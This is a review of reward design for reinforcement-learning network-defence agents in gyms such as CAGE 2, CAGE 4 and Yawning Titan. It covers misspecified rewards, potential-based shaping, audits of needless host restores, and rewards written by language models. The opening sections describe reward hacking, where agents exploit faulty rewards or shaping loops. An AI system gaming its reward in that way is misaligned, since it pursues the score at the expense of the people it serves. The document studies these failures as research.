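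Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether training leads to reward hacking, using nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each faulty reward, then measured how well the agents did on the true reward. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different strategy.

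The closest parallel to network defence is the COVID simulation, in which an agent sets the level of social distancing. One faulty reward included health and the economy but omitted the political consequences of restrictions. Agents with larger neural networks tightened restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues note that it could provoke public unrest. A defender that resets hosts on weak suspicion also acts early and ignores the harm to other people.

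Pan and colleagues sort their faulty rewards into three types, all of which have counterparts in network defence:

- *Misweighting* gives the right considerations the wrong weights, for example by setting the restore penalty at 1 when the true cost is 5.
- An *ontological* error measures the wrong thing, such as compromised hosts instead of the work that users can do.
- A *scope* error measures the right thing in too few places or over too short a time, for example by ignoring downtime after the episode ends.

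Only one of the four misweighted rewards caused the true reward to fall, whereas three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error did. This suggests that omitting users might be more dangerous than setting a restore penalty somewhat too low. But nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the harm from a wrong weight depends on how wrong it is.

The faulty and true rewards were also positively correlated in most cases, including cases of reward hacking. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers an explanation based on language models trained on human preferences, in which a reward is a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature. Optimisation favours whatever scores well, so it can amplify the spurious feature even if the reward was a good guide to quality beforehand. In network defence, a count of clean hosts might track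 good service well until an agent learns to keep hosts clean by constantly resetting them.

It is less clear that better detection would make a defender more disruptive. In the COVID simulation, Pan and colleagues found that more testing slightly lowered the true reward. In the server example, however, better detection would help. An agent that always knew which servers were compromised would restore only those, which would be right because each restore does 5 points of harm and each intrusion does 10. The restore penalty would still be wrong, but it would no longer lead the agent to reset healthy servers.

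### Shaping rewards without changing the best policy

To help an agent learn faster, designers sometimes add reward terms that do not represent real costs or benefits, a practice called *reward shaping*. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) investigated which of these additions leave the best policy unchanged.

A careless addition to the reward can create a loop that the agent exploits. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. A network defender could exploit a similar loop. If it gains 2 points for evicting an intruder and loses 1 for each step that an intruder is present, it gains a point each time it lets an intruder in for a step and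 then resets the host, but nothing for keeping the intruder out.

Ng and colleagues' solution is to give each state s a value, called its *potential*, and to add only the change in potential when the agent moves to a new state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If each compromised host lowers the potential Φ by 2 points and there is no discounting, the defender loses 2 points when an intruder gets in and gains 2 when it evicts the intruder, so the loop yields no net gain. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that some steps in a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can increase its total return by looping.

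The reason is that each potential cancels out in the following step. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the return for an episode of N steps:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential, Φ(s₀), does not depend on the agent's actions. If the final potential, Φ(s_N), is zero, shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of all policies, including imperfect ones, so even if an agent never quite learns the best policy, shaping does not make a worse policy score above a better one.

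Ng and colleagues also prove that no other kind of shaping is safe in every environment. A designer who knows more about a particular environment may have other options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

Network defence gyms usually stop after a fixed number of steps. If a designer uses the potential above but forgets to set it to zero at the end, then in the last step the agent loses the usual point for a compromised server, plus another 2 from the final potential. The threshold for restoring the server falls from 1 to one third, so the agent has an incentive to reset every doubtful server just before the episode ends. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives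 the same requirement, because no later step can cancel out the final potential.

Unlike potential-based shaping, a penalty for restoring a host changes the best policy, as it should, because resets have real downsides. In CAGE 2, resetting a healthy host with no decoys leaves the state unchanged, so without discounting its shaping reward would be zero, not −1. Converting such a penalty into a potential could also go wrong. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for turning any reward into a potential that depends on actions, and cites later work showing that the conversion can itself change the best policy.

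Ng and colleagues' theorem helps with terms meant to speed up learning, but not with deciding how heavily to penalise a reset. If the original reward ignores downtime, a version shaped according to the theorem will lead to the same needless resets, perhaps after less training.

### When the defender cannot see the true state

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues and of Ng and colleagues assume that the agent knows the state, but a network defender has only alarms and other partial evidence. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) sets out the standard response, which is to treat the agent's belief about the state as the state, because that belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to its decision.

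This does not immediately extend the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, which cover only environments with finitely many states, because a belief can take infinitely many values. Their coin-tossing argument still works, since the average of two returns does not depend on what the agent can see, but the agent must remember the toss. The general question remains open for agents that react only to their latest observation. The server example holds either way, because an agent can restore after every alarm or ignore every alarm without seeing the state, and the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

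The shaping result carries over more easily. The potentials cancel along any sequence of states, even if the agent cannot see those states, so a final potential of zero still preserves the ranking of policies. Grześ contrasts this with an earlier proof by Eck and colleagues, who allowed a non-zero final potential and could guarantee the best policy only as the episode approached infinite length. In a simulator, designers can calculate the potential from the true state. Where that is unavailable, they can use the agent's beliefs about it. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) averages the potential over the states that the agent considers possible.

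Partial observability can also lead to needless resets when the reward is correct. Suppose the restore penalty for a server is correctly set at 5, so that a reset is worthwhile only when the chance of an intruder is above 50%. An agent trained in a gym with few false alarms might learn that an alarm means a 90% chance of an intruder. On a real network where the chance is only 20%, it would still reset the server after every alarm. To distinguish this from a wrongly set restore penalty, an investigator would need to know the agent's estimate of the chance of an intruder, as well as how often it reset healthy machines.

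## What trained defenders did: audits of their actions

Researchers measure how often a trained agent causes needless disruption by running it many times and comparing each action with the condition of the host it targeted.

### Restores that were harsher than necessary

Claypoole and colleagues (2025) audited two leading CAGE 2 agents. They ran each agent 1,000 times for each of the nine combinations of attacker and episode length, and recorded the true state of every host.

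About 65 to 70% of the restores were on hosts where red had only ordinary user rights. Claypoole and colleagues say a remove, which carries no penalty, would have been enough there. If they are right, most of these agents' restores caused needless disruption, even though an intruder was present each time.

The agents did not reset machines constantly. Both scored zero, the best possible score, against the inactive Sleep attacker. Every restore loses a point, so they cannot have restored anything in those runs. Kiely and colleagues report the same for almost all the CAGE 2 entries. When red attacked, the two agents generally cleared an intrusion within a step or two, but their responses were too harsh.

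An earlier audit also suggests that trained agents rarely restore healthy hosts in CAGE 2. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) examined the six agents they had entered in the competition. Over 100 steps, these agents restored a healthy host 0.23 to 0.6 times on average. Mistaken actions were more common when they carried no penalty. One agent tried to remove intruders from healthy hosts about six times per episode, and another acted 11 times on hosts that the attacker could not reach. Wolk and colleagues suspect that the restore penalty taught the agents to avoid mistaken restores. But they counted a restore as wrong only if the host was healthy, so their figures would not include the excessive responses that Claypoole and colleagues found.

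Both audits required knowing the state of each host. Kiely and colleagues instead compared what percentage of each entry's actions were of each type. The most successful entry against Meander mostly analysed hosts and removed intruders, while two other strong entries relied on decoys. Another entry seemed to have nearly the same strategy as the most successful one, but Kiely and colleagues caution that action percentages alone cannot confirm this. An agent that restores healthy servers could have the same percentages as one that restores compromised servers.

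### Three explanations for the excessive restores

When a remove would have worked, the restore also lowered the agent's own score by a point, so choosing it was not reward hacking. An agent that knew everything about the network and maximised its return would have chosen the remove, so something besides the reward must have contributed to the choice.

Perhaps the agents could not tell how much access red had. Two of the four bits that describe each host are meant to indicate this, but the developer guide indexed by Ecosyste.ms lists only five patterns: no activity, a scan, an exploit in the previous step, an earlier exploit, and an attempted removal. None distinguishes user rights from administrator rights. Analysing a host confirms that an exploit occurred, but the guide does not say that it reveals the level of access.

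An agent could still guess from the timing, because red needs at least one more step to escalate after most exploits, but the guess may come too late. According to the guide, a remove fails if red escalates in the same step, while a restore still works. If B-line escalates in the step after a break-in, the defender would therefore need a restore in that step, although an auditor who checked the host just before it would see only user-level access.

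On this account, some of the restores that Claypoole and colleagues consider unnecessary were the only response that would have worked. Le and Stadler, however, describe blue as moving first in the simulator, which implies that the remove action would have succeeded. The entry that relied on removing intruders also did well, which suggests that removal often worked in practice.

The size of the restore penalty matters when a remove might fail. Suppose a remove on a server fails with probability f, and that blue notices the failure at once and restores the server in the next step. Restoring immediately loses 1 point. Trying the remove first loses an expected 2f points, because a failure loses 1 point for the extra step of administrator access and 1 for the restore. The immediate restore scores better whenever f is above 0.5. If the restore penalty were 5, it would score better only when f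 was above about 0.83. A low penalty can therefore encourage excessive restores even though the remove itself has no penalty.

Another possibility is that the agents learned badly. Wolk and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They trained another agent that knew which attacker it faced and received no false or missing alarms. Against B-line over 100 steps, it scored −14.94, while their best competition entry scored −11.5 without those advantages. They attribute the entry's success to B-line's predictable route, which makes accurate alarms less valuable. That could explain equal scores, but an agent that learned perfectly would not have scored lower, because it could have ignored the extra information. If poor learning can lower an agent's score by more than 3 points per episode, it could easily account for several unnecessary restores.

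The simulator's false reports of successful removals may also have contributed. The pattern that appeared after a removal showed only that the agent had tried one, so the agent had to use another step to analyse the host and check whether red was still there, which it did not need to do after a restore.

Remove also failed whenever red had exploited a program running with full system rights (as "root" on Linux or "SYSTEM" on Windows). The guide suggests this may be deliberate. In Emerson and colleagues' list of the programs on each host, one enterprise server and the operational server each have only one program open to attack, and it runs as root. By the guide's account, Remove would therefore never work on either machine.

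This restriction probably does not explain the audit's main finding directly, because breaking into a program that runs as root should give red administrator rights immediately, and those intrusions would fall outside the 65 to 70%. It could still matter indirectly. An agent that repeatedly saw removals marked as successful while red stayed in control might learn to avoid the action everywhere, including on hosts where it worked.

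The CAGE 2 competition ended about two years before Emerson and colleagues published their corrected simulator, so the entrants trained on the faulty version. Emerson and colleagues think its bugs probably influenced the defenders' strategies. Retraining the two audited agents in the corrected simulator with the same reward and counting their restores again would test this directly. If most restores were still used on user-level intrusions, the false success reports could not be the main cause of that pattern.

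### A rule that resets machines when no one attacks

The CAGE 2 organisers also published scores for four simple defenders, which Wolk and colleagues reproduce. One was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Another followed a fixed rule and responded to alarms only by restoring hosts. The third acted at random, and the fourth did nothing.

Wolk and colleagues list each defender's scores against B-line and Meander but leave out the scores against Sleep to save space. Subtracting the listed scores from the published total gives what each defender lost against Sleep. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

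| Defender | Published total | Sum of listed scores | Lost against Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −95.47 | −95.42 | 0.05 |
| Restoring rule | −823.89 | −658.39 | 165.50 |
| Random | −2,015.61 | −1,999.41 | 16.20 |
| No action | −3,112.20 | −3,112.19 | 0.01 |

When red does nothing, blue can lose points only by restoring hosts. The random defender's score supports this reading. Thirteen of the 145 actions are restores, so over the three episode lengths, which total 180 steps, it should restore about 16 hosts. At one point per restore, that matches its loss of 16.2 points. The restoring rule lost 165.5 points over the same 180 steps, so it restored a host in about 92% of them, though there was no attack. False alarms may be responsible, since Wolk and colleagues describe a green agent whose ordinary activity can trigger them.

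The restoring rule caused far more needless disruption than the trained agents, but it did not learn, so the reward did not shape its behaviour. The PPO agent did learn from the same reward, and it lost almost nothing against Sleep. A penalty of 1 point was evidently enough for an agent to learn not to restore machines on a quiet network. It may still be too low to discourage unnecessary restores during an attack, when the alternative is a remove action that might fail.

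### Resets in CAGE 4

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the two CAGE 4 defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison: KEEP, which represents the network as a graph, and H-MARL Expert, which divides its decisions between higher-level and lower-level policies. They ran each defender on the same 100 simulated episodes of 500 steps.

KEEP restored hosts about 77 times per episode and H-MARL about 37 times. At five steps per restore, that is roughly 385 and 185 steps of machine downtime per episode. The number of restores barely depended on how much damage the red agent was doing. Against a more destructive attacker that Rice and colleagues designed, both defenders lost about six times as many points, but KEEP still restored hosts 74 times per episode and H-MARL 41 times.

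They also found a penalty in the simulator's code that is missing from the reward tables in TTCP's documentation. Each restore deducts 1 point from the team's score, in addition to any penalty for interrupting users. A CAGE 4 restore that disturbs nobody therefore still loses a point, although the documentation implies that it has no penalty. This deduction made up 41.4% of KEEP's total loss and 27.3% of H-MARL's. It also accounted for about 40 of the 51 points between their scores, so most of H-MARL's lead corresponds to its smaller number of restores.

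Many of KEEP's recoveries may have been unnecessary, but it is hard to say how many. Only 45.6% were correct by KEEP's own criterion, and Rice and colleagues show that this percentage changes if an auditor judges the same recoveries by the host's true state instead of the evidence in the defender's observations. The other 54.4% were therefore not necessarily resets of healthy machines. For example, a defender that resets the design office's file server after a convincing false alarm is wrong according to the true state, but perhaps not according to the evidence it had.

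KEEP also left some real intrusions in place while it reset machines elsewhere, so resetting fewer machines would not necessarily have been better. Rice and colleagues added a supervising rule that could see the true state and ordered restores on hosts that red controlled. When the rule gave orders only to idle agents, KEEP's score excluding restore penalties improved by 37.5 points per episode, but the additional restore penalties offset 25 of those points. For those hosts, the 1-point penalty discouraged restores that would have helped users on balance.

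CAGE 4 also complicates the counting of actions. If an agent orders a restore while it is still busy with an earlier action, the simulator silently discards the order but still subtracts a point. An auditor who counts orders could therefore record resets that never happened. KEEP and H-MARL check whether they are busy, but the documented observation leaves this information out. The penalty for discarded orders can also distort scores. In another test, a supervising rule sent restore orders to KEEP's agents whether or not they were busy. With this rule, a larger share of recoveries was correct by KEEP's criterion (65.2%) than when KEEP acted alone, but the score was 333 points worse, almost entirely because every restore order lost a point.

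Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, avoided this problem by withholding new observations from an agent until it had finished its current action. They compared a standard PPO agent with agents designed to work on networks of different sizes. The standard agent learned to make less use of host restores and traffic blocks, which they attribute to the disruption of users and the restore penalty. The new agents acted in only 6 to 7% of steps, but most of those actions were restores. An agent that acts rarely can thus seem restrained while still preferring the most disruptive action. The new agents also had a different reward, based on changes in the health of their own part of the network, so the comparison does not show whether the reward or the design produced this pattern.

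### Separating the reward from other causes

An audit that records the true state can show how often an agent reset a healthy host or used a restore where a remove would have worked, but not how the agent would have behaved under a different reward. All the CAGE 2 entrants were scored with the same reward and used the same faulty simulator, so differences between their agents mostly reflect training methods, and any behaviour the agents share could come from either the reward or the simulator.

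The same reward can produce very different agents. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a corrected version of its published procedure, changing only the random seed, and the average scores ranged from −317 to −190. The score also depends on how the agent chooses its actions after training. KEEP normally picks at random according to the probabilities it has learned, and scored −187 this way. The same trained network scored −552 when it always picked the most probable action. An auditor who examined one version of KEEP in one mode could easily mistake a quirk of that version for an effect of the reward.

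A record of actions also doesn't show why an agent took them. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) notes that researchers can analyse an agent's actions but cannot directly read the behaviour encoded in its policy. It discusses training a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate a neural network so that an expert can check what the network relies on. Such a tree might show that an agent restores a server after any alarm, however weak. But the tree only approximates the policy, and the agent could have learned that rule because the penalty for restoring was low or because its remove action kept failing.

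To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers need to train agents under several rewards in the same simulator, repeat the training with different random seeds, and compare what the agents do. Bates and colleagues did this when they counted restores under sparse and dense rewards.

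## Experiments that compare reward functions

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute have run the main experiments that vary the reward while keeping the simulator fixed. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) retrained the winning CAGE 2 agent 15 times under each altered version of the CAGE 2 reward. They judged all the agents by the original CAGE 2 score.

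Bates and colleagues first varied the size of the penalties. Dividing every penalty by ten made no lasting difference against the B-line attacker, but against Meander the agents lost 43.7 points over 100 steps instead of 17.0. Scaling all penalties equally does not change the best policy, so those agents had learned badly. Multiplying every penalty by ten did no lasting harm against either attacker. When only the larger penalties were multiplied and the smallest stayed at 0.1, the agents lost 42.2 points against Meander. This also changed the penalties' relative weights, so the best policy may have shifted too, for example towards neglecting user machines.

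Adding a bonus of 0.1 or 1 to each step that would otherwise have scored zero changed the results very little. The researchers concluded that the bonus had not led agents to game the reward, for instance by failing to scan machines that might be compromised. But they based this on the CAGE 2 score and did not count the agents' actions. They also tried a curiosity reward, which rewards an agent for reaching states that its own model predicts badly. Agents trained with it did slightly worse, losing 18.1 points against B-line (16.0 without it) and 19.0 against Meander (17.0 without it).

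### Five rewards and a common score

Bates and colleagues (2026) compared rewards that differ in structure as well as size. A dense reward scores many states and actions at every step, while a sparse reward scores only a few states tied to the goal. They tested five rewards in Yawning Titan and four in MiniCAGE, the faster, corrected version of CAGE 2.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
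|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no node is compromised and red is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if red disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | Not tested |
| Complex dense | −1 per compromised node, and a penalty for some actions, including 0.5 for a restore | The default CAGE 2 reward |

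None of the sparse rewards includes a penalty for restoring a host.

In Yawning Titan, the network was a line of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes. Red entered at a fixed node. It attacked in 90% of steps, always successfully, and did nothing in the other 10%. Blue could scan the network or restore a node, and in some experiments it could also place decoys. Red moved first in some runs, blue moved first in others, and the order was random in the rest. In MiniCAGE, blue faced the B-line attacker on the usual 13-host network.

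For each combination of reward and setting, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents from different random seeds and tested each in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. This much repetition is worthwhile. In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues found that the average scores of two identical defenders could differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 episodes, only because they choose their actions partly at random.

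Agents trained on different rewards also need a common measure. Bates and colleagues use the number of compromised nodes, which they count twice in each step:

Score(t) = max(m_intra(t), m_end(t))

Here m_intra is the number of compromised nodes partway through step t, after one side has moved, and m_end is the number at the end of the step. Lower scores are better. The partway count includes break-ins that blue cleans up before the step ends. If red moves first in Yawning Titan, the best possible average is 0.9, because red briefly holds one node in 90% of steps whatever blue does. If blue moves first and can place decoys, the best possible average is zero.

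Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, had used an earlier form of this score to compare three of the rewards in Yawning Titan. They describe it as deducting 1 for any step in which a node is compromised, but some of their averages are below −26, so it must have deducted 1 for each compromised node at each step.

The compromise score leaves out downtime and lost data. A defender that reset every host continuously could score very well on it, even though nobody could use the network. The score also gives a workstation the same weight as the operational server.

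A separate measure of availability can also miss the downtime that a restore causes. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a restore in CAGE 2 as disrupting service for one step, but its availability measure rises when the defender restores a compromised server and does not fall to reflect the downtime.

### How well the agents protected the network

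The table gives the average number of compromised nodes for agents trained with PPO, overall and in the worst 5% of tests. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over all network sizes and orders of play, for agents that could place decoys.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
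| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Complex dense (default in MiniCAGE) | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the two rewards that give points for a clean network, sparse positive and sparse positive-negative, did far better than the other three. On the 50-node network with red moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of these two rewards reached the best possible score, and no agent trained on the others did. The sparse negative reward did worst. It penalises an agent only when every node is compromised, so the agent gets less feedback as it improves.

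Bates and colleagues write that one of the two best rewards performed best in every Yawning Titan configuration, but their detailed results include exceptions. When blue moves first and has no decoys, the network can be clean at the end of a step only if red happens to do nothing, so agents rarely receive the positive reward. In this setting, on 50-node networks, the sparse positive agents averaged 12.68 compromised nodes and the sparse positive-negative agents 14.31, compared with 8.30 for the dense negative agents. In the 2025 preprint, the dense reward outperformed the sparse positive one in the same setting on networks of 10 nodes or more. The dense negative reward also performed best in one set of tests with DQN, another standard learning algorithm, when blue moved first and could place decoys.

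The advantage in MiniCAGE is much smaller. Sparse positive agents averaged 0.12 fewer compromised hosts than default agents, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51). In the worst 5% of tests, sparse positive agents did worse, averaging 3.11 compromised hosts compared with 2.02 for default agents. DQN agents showed the same pattern. The study's general conclusion that sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies therefore holds for most of the Yawning Titan results but not for MiniCAGE.

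### How often the agents restored hosts

Bates and colleagues also report that sparse rewards can lead agents to "make sparing use of costly defensive actions" even when the reward function doesn't penalise those actions. The next table gives the MiniCAGE averages for one 100-step episode.

| | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All restores** | 66.33 | 75.18 | 28.60 | 85.58 |
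| Restores of user machines | 62.93 | 62.86 | 6.67 | 16.31 |
| Restores of enterprise servers | 3.01 | 5.18 | 4.76 | 57.36 |
| Restores of the operational server | 0.38 | 7.15 | 17.17 | 11.91 |
| **All removes** | 15.39 | 10.63 | 14.29 | 3.34 |
| Red's administrator access, user machines | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
| Red's administrator access, enterprise servers | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
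| Red's administrator access, operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
| **Disruptions of the operational server by red** | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |

The sparse positive agents restored hosts 22% less often than the default agents, even though only the default agents lost points for restoring. They also used the milder remove action more than four times as often. But they still restored a host in about two out of three steps. The sparse negative agents restored hosts least often and protected the network worst, so a low restore count does not show that an agent defends well.

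The agents differed more in which machines they restored than in how many restores they made. About 95% of the sparse positive agents' restores were on user machines, whereas two-thirds of the default agents' restores were on enterprise servers. If many people depend on each server, the sparse positive agents probably disrupted far fewer people. But they would have severely disrupted the work of employees at the user machines, because 63 restores spread evenly over the five machines would reset each one about every eight steps.

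The study does not report how many of the restored hosts were compromised, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Under the sparse positive reward, red had administrator access about 22 times per episode and blue restored hosts 66 times. If the 22 includes access that a restore ended within the same step, at least 44 of the 66 restores were on hosts where red had no administrator access. Removing the intruder, or doing nothing, might have been enough on those hosts. The same calculation for the default agents gives at least 51 of 86 restores.

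In Yawning Titan, the number of restores depended heavily on who moved first. The figures below are again averages per 100 steps for agents that could also place decoys.

| Order of play | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Dense negative | Complex dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red first | 100 | 100 | 67.61 | 88.40 | 81.29 |
| Blue first | 0.63 | 32.71 | 42.96 | 59.84 | 41.07 |
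| Random | 59.07 | 73.52 | 82.43 | 89.40 | 80.71 |

When red moved first, the sparse positive agents restored a node in every step. In about ten of those steps, red was idle and the network was already clean, so the agents were restoring healthy nodes. These agents had the best possible compromise score, but they restored more often than any agents trained on dense rewards. On a real network, a machine reset at every step would be permanently out of service.

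When blue moved first, the same reward led to 0.63 restores and more than 99 decoys, because a decoy placed in time stops the attack before it starts. The claim about sparing use clearly holds here. But the drop from 100 restores to fewer than one came from the simulator's turn order, and it is larger than any difference between the rewards. Real attackers and defenders do not take turns, so neither figure is strong evidence of how the agents would behave on a live network. In the random order, which Bates and colleagues consider the most realistic of the three, both rewards for a clean network led to fewer restores than either dense reward, but still to at least 59 per episode.

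### The operational server

In MiniCAGE, the red agent disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode against the sparse positive agents and 0.03 times against the default agents. This roughly ninefold increase looks like a serious drawback, because production depends on that server.

The default agents prevented 0.25 more disruptions per episode than the sparse positive agents, but this advantage looks smaller after counting the interruptions that the defenders caused. The default agents restored the operational server about 12 times per episode and the sparse positive agents about 0.4 times. On a real network, those restores would stop production too. The 11.5 extra restores are worthwhile only if one disruption does more harm than 46 restores. The CAGE 2 reward treats a disruption as ten times as harmful as a restore. A ratio of 46 is possible, since sabotage can damage equipment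 and a restore might take only minutes, but a factory would need to estimate the ratio before choosing between the two kinds of agent.

Bates and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the difference. The agents trained with sparse positive rewards may not have explored enough, in which case better training settings could help. Alternatively, the surest way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice the enterprise servers and keep the attacker busy there, a strategy they consider untenable for a real organisation.

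Bates and colleagues also rescored the agents with the default CAGE 2 reward. The sparse positive agents had a worse mean than the default agents (−1.37 per step against −0.99) but a better median (−0.97 against −1.09), which suggests that most of them did well and a few did very badly. They attribute the poor mean to disruptions of the operational server. However, the reported 0.28 disruptions would lose only 2.8 points per episode, while the gap between the agents' mean and median is 40 points. Either other losses explain most of the gap or the reported number of disruptions is too low.

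### Whether the rewards or the learning made the difference

Much of the difference between the rewards seems to come from how easily the algorithms learn from them. The dense negative reward deducts a point for each compromised node, so it is almost the compromise score with the sign reversed. An agent that learned perfectly from it should do extremely well on that score, yet in Yawning Titan the agents trained on it had about three times as many compromised nodes as those trained on the sparse positive-negative reward.

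In the simplest setting, red moves first and blue has no decoys. Blue receives its observations only at the end of each step, so it must act before it can observe whether red has just attacked. Its best policy under the sparse positive reward is to restore the entry node every time, which keeps the network clean at the end of every step. This policy is also best under the dense negative reward, because it loses no points.

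Restoring the node is also best under the complex dense reward, because it loses 0.5 points, while skipping the restore loses an expected 0.9 points immediately and gives red a chance to spread. All three rewards therefore favour the same behaviour. The sparse positive agents found it and averaged 0.90 compromised nodes, but the dense negative agents averaged 3.22 and the complex dense agents 3.80. In this setting, the dense rewards were harder to learn from than the sparse one, but they were not misspecified relative to it.

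Bates and colleagues tested whether the successful rewards worked because they include positive numbers. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that a clean network scored 0 and any other network scored −1. This doesn't change the best policy when episode length is fixed. On a 10-node network, the altered reward did about as well as the original in most settings, so the positive sign was not the main cause. But when they tried a wider range of constants, the results at first varied widely. In the software they used, PPO's two tasks, choosing actions and predicting future reward, share a limit on the size of updates. A constant that produced large prediction errors therefore left little of each update for improving the agent's actions. After they separated the two tasks and tuned some settings, most of the variation disappeared.

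Poor learning probably also explains why the default agents in MiniCAGE restored hosts so often. They lost about 99 points per episode (a mean score of −0.99 per step), including about 86 from the restore penalty. In the 2023 experiments, the retrained CAGE 2 winner lost an average of only 16.0 points per episode against the same attacker under the same reward, so it cannot have averaged more than about 16 restores per episode. The bug fixes in MiniCAGE may account for part of this gap, but the best policy under the default reward seems unlikely to involve anywhere near 86 restores. The 2026 study used the learning software's standard settings with almost no tuning, and Bates and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might improve the results.

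The experiments provide good evidence that a sparse reward for keeping the network clean can help ordinary algorithms learn to protect it, but much weaker evidence that the resulting agents will avoid unnecessary restores. If restores carry no penalty, each one uses up only a step. A perfect learner would then restore a healthy file server if doing so made a clean network even slightly more likely than any other action would. The restraint of the sparse positive agents in MiniCAGE could therefore disappear with better training.

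Bates and colleagues do not claim that sparse rewards are better in general, and they have not tested them on real networks. A sparse reward worked partly because every episode began with the network clean or nearly clean, so the agents encountered the rewarded state early and often.

### Rewards and advice from language models

Two other studies used language models to help design rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Cyberwheel defenders on the experts' baseline reward and on the two "proactive" rewards that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. They also had Claude write new values for the attacker's actions, to represent a stealthy attacker and an aggressive one. The attacker followed the same script in every case, and the new values changed only how many points the defender lost when the attacker succeeded.

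They measured how long each defender delayed the attacker's first damaging action on a 15-host network. For each combination, they reported the number of steps that the defender could hold out with 95% probability:

| Values for the attacker's actions | Expert reward | First proactive reward | Second proactive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

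Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using the expert-designed defender against the baseline attacker and switching to the second proactive defender against the other two. But all three attackers behave identically, so the defender could not tell them apart. The results could equally support always using the agent that held out for 18 steps. Even that choice would be tentative, because each figure depends on the worst two or three of 50 episodes.

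The experiments did not measure disruption to users, and there was little to measure because these defenders could not restore or isolate hosts. They did count how often the agents acted. For example, before the first damage, the first proactive agent spent 39.5% of its steps placing decoys when trained with the aggressive values, and 35.1% when trained with the stealthy ones.

The same rewards could cause problems in a gym with more disruptive actions. Both of the model's rewards deduct at least 5 points for doing nothing, so if someone added a restore action with a one-off penalty of 5, resetting a healthy machine would score better than leaving it alone. A request for a more proactive defender can thus unintentionally produce a reward that favours needless disruption.

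In *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026), a language model advises the agent during training instead of writing the whole reward. When an intruder appears on a new host, the system records the situation. It periodically sends a selection of these records to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which recommends an action for each host. In CAGE 2, the options are to analyse the host, remove the intruder or restore the host. The agent then earns a small bonus for choosing the recommended action in a similar situation. The agent does not use the language model after training.

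The bonuses favour restoring, which is more disruptive than removing or analysing. The recommended action earns 0.01 points. Among the alternatives, a restore earns 0.005, a remove 0.003 and an analysis 0.0015. A restore also earns the full 0.01 when an intruder spreads to a host that the latest advice does not mention.

These bonuses are tiny compared with CAGE 2's penalty of 1 for a restore, although they would have more effect if the training software scaled down the environment's rewards before adding the bonuses. They are not potential-based, so they could in principle change which policy is best, and Martinez and colleagues do not claim that they leave it unchanged.

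Over 100 steps of CAGE 2, the advised agents lost 17.9 points against B-line, while ordinary PPO agents lost 21.5 and the best agents with potential-based shaping lost 24.7. Against Meander, the losses were 28.6, 30.4 and 34.2 points respectively. The advice made more difference early in training than at the end. The ordinary PPO result is further evidence that the default MiniCAGE agents, which lost about 99 points, were far from the best policy for that reward.

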